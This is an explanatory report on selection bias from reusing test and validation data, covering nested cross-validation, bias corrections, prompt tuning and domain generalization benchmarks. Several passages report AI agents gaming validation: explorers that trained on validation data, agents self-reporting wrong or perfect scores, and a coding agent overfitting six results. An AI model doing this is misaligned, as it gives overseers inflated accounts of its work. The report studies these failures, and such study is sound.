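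The number of possible models depends on how detailed the answers from the test set are. Suppose a researcher tests fifty models, one after another, on 5,000 items, and wants a margin of error that holds with 95% probability. If she sees a four-digit score each time, there are 10,000 possible answers to each query, and the margin is about 21 points, which is too wide to be useful. If she learns only whether the new model beat the best so far, there are only two possible answers, and the margin falls to about 6 points.

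Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used this idea in the Ladder, a 2015 design for competition leaderboards. It updates a team's best score only when a new submission beats it, and it rounds the reported score. Teams learn little from most submissions, which limits how much they can overfit.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check whether years of reuse had inflated the scores. If it had, the later models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. On ImageNet, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the leading model lost 10.7, so the leader's advantage over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Progress on the old test set carried over to the new images, even though every model scored lower on them.

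Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, shows competitors a public leaderboard throughout a competition but uses a separate test set to decide the final ranking. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring, but Kaggle competitors know that hidden data will decide the result, which gives them a reason to distrust the public score that a researcher lacks when she publishes the score she tunes on.

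### Why reuse does so little harm

Several explanations for the limited overfitting could be true at once. Mania and colleagues found that models make similar mistakes, so a thousand models vary much less than a thousand independent guesses would. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a test with many classes leaves less room for overfitting through reuse. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt argued the same year that real analysts do not behave like the worst case in the theory. For example, they give more weight to recent results and stay near their starting points.

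Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test another explanation, which is that successful methods are simple to describe. After years of experiments on a benchmark, a researcher may come away with only a short recipe, such as a type of network, a training algorithm and a learning-rate schedule. A recipe that short cannot encode the peculiarities of thousands of individual test items.

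They tested this with AI agents, which are useful here because a new agent remembers nothing of the previous one's work. One agent, the explorer, improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only a validation score for each attempt. A second agent compressed the explorer's method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, the reproducer, received the prompt and the training data, but not the explorer's code or access to the validation set. All three were instances of Claude Opus. The eight tasks included image classification, census data, language modelling and image generation.

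With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had found an improvement. With an empty prompt, it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the prompt contained useful information. The recipe for one language model differed from the default settings in about thirty ways, yet it still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the prompt had no room for details such as the batch size, and the results got much worse.

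Bertran and colleagues also tested a variant of the Ladder in which explorers learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On held-out data, these explorers did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Apparently, most of the useful information in a validation score is whether a change helped.

The second restriction also gives a guarantee. By the *j*-th improvement in *T* attempts, the explorer has learned only when the improvements happened. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are *C*(*T*−1, *j*−1) possible histories. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the margin is about 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation for classification gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points in the experiments, where the observed gaps between validation and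 held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

The explanation would be useless if short prompts could reproduce any result, so the researchers also tried to make reproduction fail. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means, let them see the individual validation examples and, on several tasks, shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers often trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. At each of those 38, reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer. They failed at only 6 of the other 64.

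The experiments support the general idea, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary test-tuning than they might seem. A 5% tolerance on a model with 95% accuracy is nearly 5 points, and Fregonara and colleagues measured inflation of 0.1 to 3 points, so a method could owe all of its apparent advantage to selection bias and still pass. The deliberate overfitting was also crude, since training on the validation examples is a much larger violation than choosing the highest of many scores.

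The guarantee for short prompts is weak too. For a 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, with 5,000 validation items, the margin is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it covers every possible string of tokens, while the agents write in a much narrower shorthand.

The approach builds on a 2021 proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, who measure overfitting by how much one would have to tell a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from reuse of the test set. A current language model used as the reproducer doesn't meet that condition, because its training data includes years of papers about what works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few tokens may be enough for it to reproduce a result partly because it has already been trained on the results of earlier reuse. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that the model has memorised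 validation examples, and suggest using datasets collected after its training ended.

### Automated searches that do go wrong

Other experiments with AI agents have found larger gaps. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which agents build models and receive medals based on where they would have placed among the human competitors. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

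The gap of 9 to 13 points is the difference between a winner chosen on the test data and one chosen on validation data, the same kind of comparison that Fregonara and colleagues made. Part of the gap is the luck of the test-chosen winner, and the rest is a real loss from picking a worse submission. The gap therefore overstates how much validation scores mislead agents, and more careful validation could not recover all of it.

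Much of the loss is avoidable, though. In the usual setup, each agent decides how to split its data and reports its own validation score. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system this way, it beat 56.8% of human competitors on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours, so the two extra days of searching didn't help. They then fixed one split for all candidates, hid its labels from the agents and did the scoring outside the agents' control. The figures rose to 71.8% and 76.0%. The chosen submission still ranked about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score.

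They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. As evidence, they point out that choosing the final submission on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on data the search had never used. In this report's terms, the noise still caused selection bias. When each candidate has its own split, an easy split raises only that candidate's score, and the search favours that candidate as if it were a better model. With one fixed split, all candidates share that noise, so it does not affect the choice. Some of the self-reported scores were also clearly wrong, such as perfect results from faulty evaluation code.

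Results with newer models fit this account. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours on selected MLE-bench competitions. When the agents made many independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, they finished 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best test score. A single agent working in one long session fell only 1.9 points short, presumably because it reused the same validation code throughout. In a separate test on 14 competitions, running three such sessions in parallel raised the best available result by 2.5 points but improved the chosen submission by only 1.3. The confidence intervals for these differences are wide.

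Some newer benchmarks keep validation and test data separate by design. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows agents only validation results for 100 steps, then runs the code with the best validation score once on hidden test data. It records the absolute difference between the two scores, which doesn't show whether the validation score was too high or too low.

The most extreme failure comes from a search with very little validation data. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheaper way to test AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They asked a coding agent to find a method for choosing 32 of a benchmark's 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. The coding agent had results from six models. It could change both how to choose tasks and how to turn the results into a prediction,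 and it saw the validation error of every method it tried.

The validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 over the course of 34 methods. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is too few to tell whether the methods got slightly worse, but it is enough to show that almost none of the apparent improvement was real. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and some of them will predict six known scores almost perfectly by chance. The explorers in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues also searched adaptively, and often for longer, but most of their validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

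## What can be reported when there is only one held-out split?

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled examples and can't get more. She trains ten configurations of a network on 1,600 of them and scores each on the other 400. The best one gets 83.4%. Scores selected this way are too high on average, because she used the same 400 examples to choose the configuration and to score it, and she has no untouched data left to check it on.

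Assume, as in the earlier examples, that the ten networks' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Sampling noise on 400 examples has a standard deviation of 2 points. By the selection-bias formula, a winner that scores 83.4% then has a true accuracy of about 80.7% on average, so most of its lead over the networks' average is luck. She has several ways to deal with this, which differ in the effort they take and in what the final number measures.

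### Dividing the split

She can divide the 400 examples at random into two halves, pick the best network on one half and score it once on the other. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that network's accuracy.

Choosing on 200 examples is noisier than choosing on 400, so the winner's true accuracy drops slightly, to 80.5% on average. The larger loss is in precision, because the 200 examples left for reporting give a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, which is wider than most improvements claimed in papers.

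If she can spare some training data, it is better to take the selection examples from the 1,600 training examples and keep all 400 held-out examples for testing. The margin of error is then 3.9 points, and she can retrain the winning configuration on all 1,600 afterwards. But she would be comparing the configurations after training them on less data, which may favour the wrong one.

The reporting half remains a fair test only if the researcher doesn't use it for tuning. Putting related examples in both halves can also bias the result. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the model is meant for new people, the data contain only 30 independent units, so all of one person's segments belong in the same half.

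In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) points out that neural networks complicate the usual three-way split in language processing. Researchers pick each model version's checkpoint on the validation split, which inflates its score there, so many compare versions on the test set instead. He counted how many new models each of 100 random papers from a leading conference scored on test data. Half of the 2010 papers scored fewer than four new models, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers.

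He proposes a fourth split, the tuning split, used only to pick the checkpoint. Researchers then use the validation split to compare versions of the method, and the test set to confirm the comparison between the best version and the baseline. To recover the data lost to the tuning split, they can add that split to the training data for the final run and pick that run's checkpoint on the validation split.

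Van der Goot tried this with two syntactic parsers on nine datasets. The extra split changed at least one of the chosen hyperparameters on all nine datasets for one parser and on six for the other. None of the differences in test score were statistically significant, so he found no evidence that the extra split produced better models. It does let researchers compare and analyse versions on validation data that had no part in training them.

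### Nested cross-validation

A single split uses the data inefficiently because each example has only one role. Ordinary cross-validation uses every example for both training and scoring. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts (called folds), trains five times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out folds. But if she does this for ten configurations and reports the best average, that score again has selection bias.

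Nested cross-validation puts the whole selection process inside another round of cross-validation. With the 2,000 examples, it would work like this:

1. Cut the data into five outer folds of 400 and set one aside.
2. Cut the other 1,600 examples into four inner folds. For each of the ten configurations, train on three of them and score on the fourth, four times over.
3. Train the configuration with the best inner average on all 1,600 examples, and score it once on the outer fold.
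4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, making a new choice each time, and average the five outer scores. This is the number to report.
5. To get a model for actual use, run ordinary cross-validation on all 2,000 examples, and train the winning configuration on everything.

Each round scores its chosen configuration on an outer fold that was not used to choose it. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, performs on a dataset of about this size. It does not describe any single network, because the five rounds may pick five different configurations.

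Baygin and colleagues give the number of networks to train as *K*ₒ(*K*ᵢ × *m* + 1), for *K*ₒ outer folds, *K*ᵢ inner folds and *m* configurations. Here that is 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205, and the last step adds 51.

| What the researcher does | Average reported accuracy | Average true accuracy of her network | 95% margin (points) | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the winner's score on all 400 | 83.4% | 80.7% | not valid | 10 |
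| Picks on 200, reports on the other 200 | 80.5% | 80.5% | ±5.5 | 10 |
| Runs nested cross-validation on all 2,000 | 81.1% | 81.1% | about ±1.7 | 256 |

The last row assumes that networks trained on 1,200 examples are as good as networks trained on 2,000. Real networks usually improve with more data, so the reported figure would be a little too low. The margin is also approximate, because the five outer networks share most of their training data.

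Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how much the outer loop can matter. They simulated measurements of 6,000 genes in 40 patients with no real difference between the two classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. When they tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, the selected configuration's cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

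With an outer loop that left out one patient at a time, the error estimate for the first classifier was 54.2%, slightly pessimistic. Varma and Simon put this down to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but that seems unlikely because these data contained nothing to learn. The classifier assigns a patient to the class with the nearer average, and leaving a patient out makes the average of that patient's own class a little noisier, and therefore farther from the patient. Training size is a more plausible explanation for their simulation with real class differences, where nested cross-validation gave 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

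Nested cross-validation works only if every step that depends on the data happens inside the loops. The steps Varma and Simon list are choosing the input variables, the type of classifier and its settings. A researcher who picks the most informative genes using data from all 40 patients before running the loops will still get a result that is far too good. The bias also returns if she runs nested cross-validation for a dozen methods and reports the best outer score, because she has then used the outer folds to choose a method.

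### Is the outer loop worth it?

The outer loop of nested cross-validation matters most when methods differ in how much tuning they allow. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that low noise in a selection score matters at least as much as low bias, because noise leads to overtuning. They compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that has a separate setting for each input variable. The flexible version looked better on the scores used for tuning, but under nested cross-validation the simple one was significantly better on seven of thirteen datasets and the flexible one on one.

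Cawley later co-wrote a study that found the outer loop mostly unnecessary for a different purpose, choosing between algorithms. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested cross-validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which chooses between algorithms by their best tuning scores. They used 115 two-class datasets and checked the chosen algorithms on data that neither procedure had seen.

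The two procedures chose the same algorithm in 71% of cases when there were three strong candidates and in 62% when there were twelve. Choosing at random would have given 33% and 8% agreement. When the procedures chose different algorithms, the difference in accuracy on the unseen data was usually smaller than the error of the nested estimate.

This result is about choosing an algorithm, and it doesn't make the flat score safe to publish. Wainer and Cawley say it applies to practitioners who want a good classifier for one problem, not to scientists who want to show that one algorithm beats another. Gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) ranked first on average by flat scores and random forests (also based on trees) ranked third, but the two swapped places under nested scores. Gradient boosting had one more hyperparameter than its closest rivals, which may explain its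 advantage under flat scores. None of the algorithms had more than three hyperparameters, so the result may not extend to deep networks.

In the case with 2,000 examples, flat cross-validation would require training 51 networks instead of 256 and would pick an equally good configuration, but it would overstate the accuracy by about 0.9 points.

According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which deals with predicting the properties of chemicals, selection bias may be negligible, and so hardly need correction, when the researcher compares only a few stable models. Also according to the paper, leaving out more data in ordinary cross-validation cannot be relied on to correct the bias. It makes the estimate more pessimistic, which at some point cancels the selection bias, but nobody can tell in advance where that point is.

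### Correcting the winner's score

A researcher who cannot afford to retrain may be able to estimate the bias from scores she already has. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, start from the fact that cross-validation gives a separate error for every configuration on every fold. On each fold, they take the overall winner's error and subtract the error of the configuration that did best on that fold alone. The average of these differences is the estimated bias:

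corrected error = winner's cross-validation error + average over folds of (winner's error on the fold − lowest error on the fold)

One test of a correction for the bias in the winning configuration's cross-validation error used gene measurements from 128 tissue samples, half for training and half for testing. The winning configuration had a cross-validation error of 4.7% and a test error of 8%. The correction added 2.7 points, which raised the estimate to 7.4%.

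The correction can never be negative, and it overshoots when the folds are small. In a simulation with 40 examples and no signal, a nearest-neighbour classifier's best cross-validation error was 43.0%, its corrected error was 57.7%, and its true error was 50%. Each of the ten folds held only four examples, so some configuration could easily do very well on one fold by luck. With five folds of eight examples, the corrected error was 52.4%. The correction also added about 2 points to another classifier's error estimate, which was already almost exactly right.

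*Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018) addresses the fold-size problem with a method that also works for a single held-out split. Researchers need a record of how each candidate did on each example. They randomly divide the examples into two halves, find the best candidate on each half, and measure how much worse that candidate does on the other half. They then average the two gaps, divide by √2, and use the result to correct the winner's score on the full split. They divide by √2 because selection bias on half the data is about √2 times as large as on all of it.

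In the running example, the network that does best on one half scores, on average, 84.6% there and 80.5% on the other half. Dividing the 4.1-point gap by √2 gives 2.9, and subtracting that from 83.4% gives 80.5%, close to the true 80.7%. She trains no extra networks and still uses all 400 examples to choose.

Guan's second method adds random noise to the validation scores before choosing a candidate. She then scores that candidate on another noisy copy, whose noise is independent of the copy used to choose, and averages over 100 draws. The result applies to choosing by noisy scores, which is a slightly different rule from choosing by the original scores, but the models chosen this way were about as good.

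Both methods did well in her simulations. In one with 100 examples, 2,000 input variables and no signal, the winning model had a measured error of 44.5% and a true error of 50%, and the two methods corrected the measured error to 49.1% and 49.4%. In most settings, 90% bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating the estimate on resampled data, contained the true error in 87% to 97% of simulations.

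A real search may not meet the conditions for the guarantees. For the first method, Guan assumes that every candidate is either practically tied with the best or clearly worse. The running example breaks this assumption, but this does little harm. More seriously, the guarantee, like the simple bound on selection bias, does not cover candidates designed using earlier scores. If the researcher deleted the records of failed attempts, the correction will probably be too small.

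### Repeated splits for tuned prompts and programs

The same problem arises with language models when a program called a tuner searches for better instructions, worked examples or ways of combining several calls to a fixed model. The tuner may score many versions on the same benchmark items, and authors often report the best score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the score of one lucky prompt is the wrong thing to estimate. They define *procedure performance* as the expected score on a new item when someone runs the tuner with a given budget on a fresh sample of development items and then uses whatever it returns. The average covers the choice of development items, the randomness of the tuner and the new items. Nested cross-validation estimates the same kind of quantity, but rerunning a tuner many times is expensive. Their protocol, SIREN,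 starts after a single search:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept.
2. Take evaluation items that the tuner never used, and divide them at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Score each prompt on the scoring part, and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out part.
5. Repeat with new random divisions, ten in all, and average the results.
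6. Compute a bootstrap interval by giving each item a random weight, 2,000 times, which allows for the item's effect on the prompt weights as well as on the final score.

They tested this on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven language models, two tuners and four budgets. In each of the 176 combinations, they asked whether the tuned system beat the same model with its default prompt. Reporting the winner's score gave the wrong answer in 67 of them (38%), always by making the tuned system look too good. SIREN gave the wrong answer in 9.

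Those figures make the winner's score look less accurate than it is, because the correct answer was defined by SIREN's weighting rule. The weights depend only weakly on the scores: a prompt with 40% accuracy gets about 11% more weight than one with 30%, so the rule is close to picking a prompt from the shortlist at random. Most authors would use the best prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the rule it describes, the winner's score was right in 165 of the 176 combinations, as many as SIREN, and was too high by only 0.22 points on average. This second check treated the benchmark items as the whole population, so it probably understates the bias on new questions. Even so, most of the 67 reversals seem to come from a disagreement about which prompt to use, not from luck.

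An author who will use the best prompt can keep the repeated divisions and drop the weights, picking the top prompt on each scoring part. In the same check, this was off by 0.56 points on average over ten divisions, compared with 1.28 points for a single division. But its intervals are less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In one simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, while those from SIREN's weighted version did so 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

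The winner's curse was much clearer in a simulation in which all prompts were equally good. With 500 items, the best of three prompts scored 1.5 points too high, and the best of fifty scored 4.0 points too high. A system with fifty prompts beat an identical system with three in 94% of trials. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.4 points of the true scores.

SIREN still requires dividing the data, since the evaluation items have to be separate from the tuner's. Zhang and colleagues used 100 items for tuning and more than 1,100 for evaluation, which is far more than someone with 400 items has. The interval also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the tuning search were run again. As a check, they ran nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions, with 20 complete reruns of the tuner. It gave 32.4% and SIREN gave 32.7%, but one model and one subject are not enough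 to show that the two methods agree in general.

### Deciding in advance, or collecting more data

If the researcher commits to one configuration before she looks at the 400 held-out examples, the whole split is a valid test set. She trains one network, and the margin of error is 3.9 points. An average configuration has a true accuracy of 80.0%, only half a point below that of the configuration she would get by choosing on 200 examples, and a sensible default may well be better than average.

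A researcher can also fix some settings and tune the rest. In *Reflections on the tune split*, van der Goot says he found his tuning split frustrating after using it for a while, because it needed plenty of data, an extra training run at the end and a new way of dividing every existing dataset. He now suggests treating the number of passes through the training data like any other hyperparameter, tuning it once and then keeping it. Each run then ends at the same point and the researcher takes the last checkpoint, which leaves one less choice to make on the validation split.

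If default settings come from papers that tuned on the same benchmark, the held-out examples have already influenced them.

Collecting new labelled data gives the cleanest answer, but a margin of error of one point at 80% accuracy would take about 6,100 new examples. The researcher would also have to score the baselines on them, because new data are rarely exactly as hard as the old, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets showed. The new test set stays clean only until someone uses it to choose between models, unless its owner hides the labels or limits the feedback, as the Ladder leaderboard algorithm does.

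### What to write when none of this was done

Often the paper is nearly finished, the logs are gone and only the winning configuration's score remains. The researcher can still report it accurately as a validation score after selection. Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that played no part in development, which rules out "test accuracy" here. The paper could include the sentence "The best of ten configurations reached 83.4% on the 400 validation examples that we used to choose between them; we had no separate test set."

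The count should also include candidates that are easy to forget. If she also kept the best of twenty checkpoints from each run, she should write "ten configurations with twenty checkpoints each". If she tried five more configurations and abandoned them, she should report fifteen configurations.

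## Which data may be used to choose a model meant for unfamiliar conditions?

The remedies for having a single held-out split all rely on held-out examples that resemble the ones the model will meet later, and under distribution shift the researcher has none. Suppose she has labelled scans from three hospitals and wants a tumour detector for hospitals she has never worked with. If she chooses a learning rate on held-out scans from those three hospitals, she learns which network is best there, but a different one may be best elsewhere. A benchmark will usually supply labelled scans from a fourth hospital as the test. She would probably choose better if she used those scans, but her result would then apply only to people who already have labelled data from the new hospital, and the method was meant to work without such data.

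A *domain* is one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *Domain generalization* means training on several domains and doing well on one that is missing from the training data.

A drop in accuracy on the new domain doesn't by itself make selection harder. In *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of videos, brain recordings and other time series, ERM recognised signed words with 86.6% accuracy under familiar conditions and 53.4% with unseen signers. But if every candidate loses about as much, the best network on familiar data is still the best one on the new domain. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, for example, the order of the models hardly changed. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found a linear relation between accuracy on familiar and on shifted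 data, and two that found exceptions.

### Where ordinary validation picks the wrong model

The best-known exception is Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Its makers started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed it in three steps:

1. Put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and the digits 5 to 9 in the other.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model that reads every digit correctly is right 75% of the time.
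3. Colour each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

A network that uses only colour scores 85% on held-out images from the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. A network that uses only the digit scores 75% in all three domains. Validation on the training domains therefore favours the colour network by ten points. A larger validation split would only measure this gap more precisely, and the corrections for selection bias would not remove it, because it does not come from sampling noise.

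*Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) reports a negative correlation between performance on familiar images and performance on the test images, even in a variant where the test digits are all white instead of having their colours reversed.

### Two kinds of leak

Labelled data from the test domain can influence model selection in two ways. The first is an *item leak*, in which the researcher chooses a model using the same items she reports results on. This is ordinary tuning on the test set, and the selection bias it causes shrinks as the test set grows.

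A *condition leak* occurs when a researcher chooses a model using other items from the test domain. Suppose she randomly splits 20,000 scans from the test hospital in half, chooses a network on one half and reports its accuracy on the other. The result is an unbiased estimate of the network's accuracy in that hospital, but she can't claim that the method reached this accuracy without labelled data from the new conditions. A larger test set doesn't fix this, and even a little labelled data can be enough to guide the choice. On Colored MNIST, a few dozen labelled test images are enough to distinguish a network with 10% accuracy from one with 75%.

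The condition leak is also more likely to change a ranking. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test set, the order barely moved, because the gain was luck and all the architectures had roughly the same amount of it. With a condition leak, a method gains more if its configurations behave very differently from one another in the new domain. A method with an extra setting that works at only a few values can gain a great deal, while ERM may gain little. (Group labels in a validation set can give one method a similar advantage.)

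### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters. Any way of choosing them assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and nobody can test that assumption in advance. Some earlier papers had used unstudied heuristics, and others may have used the test data, since they didn't describe their selection at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that applies the same three selection rules to every method.

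*Training-domain validation* is the ordinary procedure. The researcher sets aside 20% of each training domain, trains models on the rest, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. She assumes that the training and test domains are similar enough for the same model to do well in both.

In *leave-one-domain-out cross-validation*, the researcher trains a network for each configuration and each training domain, using only the other training domains, and scores it on the one left out. She picks the configuration with the best average score and retrains it on all the training domains. She assumes that the training and test domains are all drawn from one population of domains. The method takes a lot of compute, since three training domains require three networks per configuration. Each of those networks also learns from fewer domains than the final network will.

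*Oracle selection*, which DomainBed calls test-domain validation, uses labelled data from the test domain. DomainBed limits it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration. Every network trains for the same number of steps, and only its last checkpoint counts. If early stopping were allowed, a researcher could score each network at hundreds of points during training. DomainBed selects on 20% of the test domain and reports on the other 80%, so no example is used for both, but selection still draws on the test conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard the result as a valid benchmark score, and they add that it can also be too low because the query limit reduces the number of combinations considered.

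### What DomainBed found

The study compared nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets, hiding each domain in turn and trying 20 random configurations of each algorithm per hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new configurations, starting parameters and data splits, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between runs. They trained 45,900 networks in total. Training-domain validation and oracle selection can share networks, so across the datasets' 31 domains they account for 31 × 9 × 20 × 3 = 16,740. Leave-one-domain-out presumably accounts for the rest.

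The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains, in per cent. Colored MNIST was built to demonstrate the method called invariant risk minimization (IRM).

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
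| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also outperformed the best published averages on four datasets. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, it reached 85.7%, compared with a published best of 84.5%. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's higher accuracy to a larger network, strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They note that rival methods might improve with the same treatment, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers, but it suggests that many reported gains came from comparison with a weak baseline.

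Leave-one-domain-out did worst, mainly because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it lowered ERM's accuracy by only about 0.8 points. Apart from Colored MNIST, oracle selection helped ERM most on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On Office-Home, oracle selection was slightly worse than ordinary validation.

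### Colored MNIST under each rule

IRM looks for features that call for the same classifier in every training domain. In its practical form, it adds a penalty to ERM's objective:

objective = sum over training domains of [error + λ × (slope of the error as the model's outputs are scaled up or down)²]

The slope is zero in a domain if no rescaling of the outputs would reduce the error there. A network that relies on colour can't have zero slope in both training domains, because the right confidence is 80% in one and 90% in the other. A network that reads the digit can, because 75% confidence is right in both. With λ = 0 the method is the same as ERM, so its results depend on λ, and researchers have no principled way of choosing it.

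In the original experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain and ERM reached 17.1%. But according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRM's inventors chose the configuration whose lowest accuracy across all domains, including the test domain, was highest, and they set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily. Later papers reused the IRM settings. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes another method, uses exactly the settings that a 50-trial search had found for IRM, including a penalty weight of 91,257.18613115903, in its own Colored MNIST experiment. Reusing settings can leak information about the test domain into a paper's results even if its authors did not run the search.

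DomainBed gave IRM and ERM the same hyperparameter search. IRM won by 70.2% to 58.5% under oracle selection, but ERM was ahead by 0.2 points under training-domain validation. IRM's whole advantage came from the runs that held out the domain with reversed colours, where it reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0% with oracle selection. Both scored about 10% on that domain with training-domain validation. On the other two domains, the methods were within half a point of each other under oracle selection.

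So some configurations of IRM do learn to read the digits, but training-domain validation selects configurations that use colour instead. Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't help. With the reversed domain hidden, only two domains remain, so holding one out leaves IRM with a single training domain and nothing to compare it with. Colour also predicts the label in the domain held out for validation, and both methods again scored 10.0%.

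Unequal tuning doesn't fully explain the original result. In the 2021 paper on IRM, both methods were also trained 100 times with random settings from the same distribution, and IRM still had clearly lower test error on the original problem. But choosing a network by its performance in the training domains would have selected one that did notably worse than a model that always outputs zero.

With oracle selection, IRM's average in the table is 0.3 points higher than ERM's, but this lead is due to one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind ERM.

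### What oracle results are good for

An oracle result can still be informative if it is labelled as one. It shows whether a method ever produces a good network, but not whether anyone could find that network without test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for methods that have no selection rule yet, provided that researchers disclose them, limit access to the test domain, and don't compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

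*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a checkpoint from each training run. Ordinary selection takes the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the training domains, while oracle selection takes the one that did best in the test domain. Ordinary selection recovered only about 53% of the possible gain in one setting and 26% in another. One network was 1.03 points worse than ERM with ordinary selection and 2.80 points better with oracle selection. The paper concludes that model selection is a major bottleneck.

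The conclusion is plausible, but these figures probably overstate the potential. The checkpoint that scores best on the test data can't score worse there than the one chosen by validation, and some of its lead is luck on the items used to choose it. DomainBed avoids this leak by scoring only the last checkpoint on separate data. The comparison with ERM is fair only if ERM's checkpoint is also chosen by its test score.

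Testing each trained model on several domains can also reduce the leakage that comes from choosing a model with test data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that it is easier to fit a configuration to cartoons or to photographs than to both. They trained on three domains of a six-domain dataset and tested on the other three. They defined leakage as the test accuracy of the configuration chosen by the oracle minus that of the one chosen by training-domain validation. In four such experiments, leakage was between 0.07 and 1.26 points when a configuration was chosen separately for each test domain, and 35% to 79% lower when one configuration was chosen for all three.

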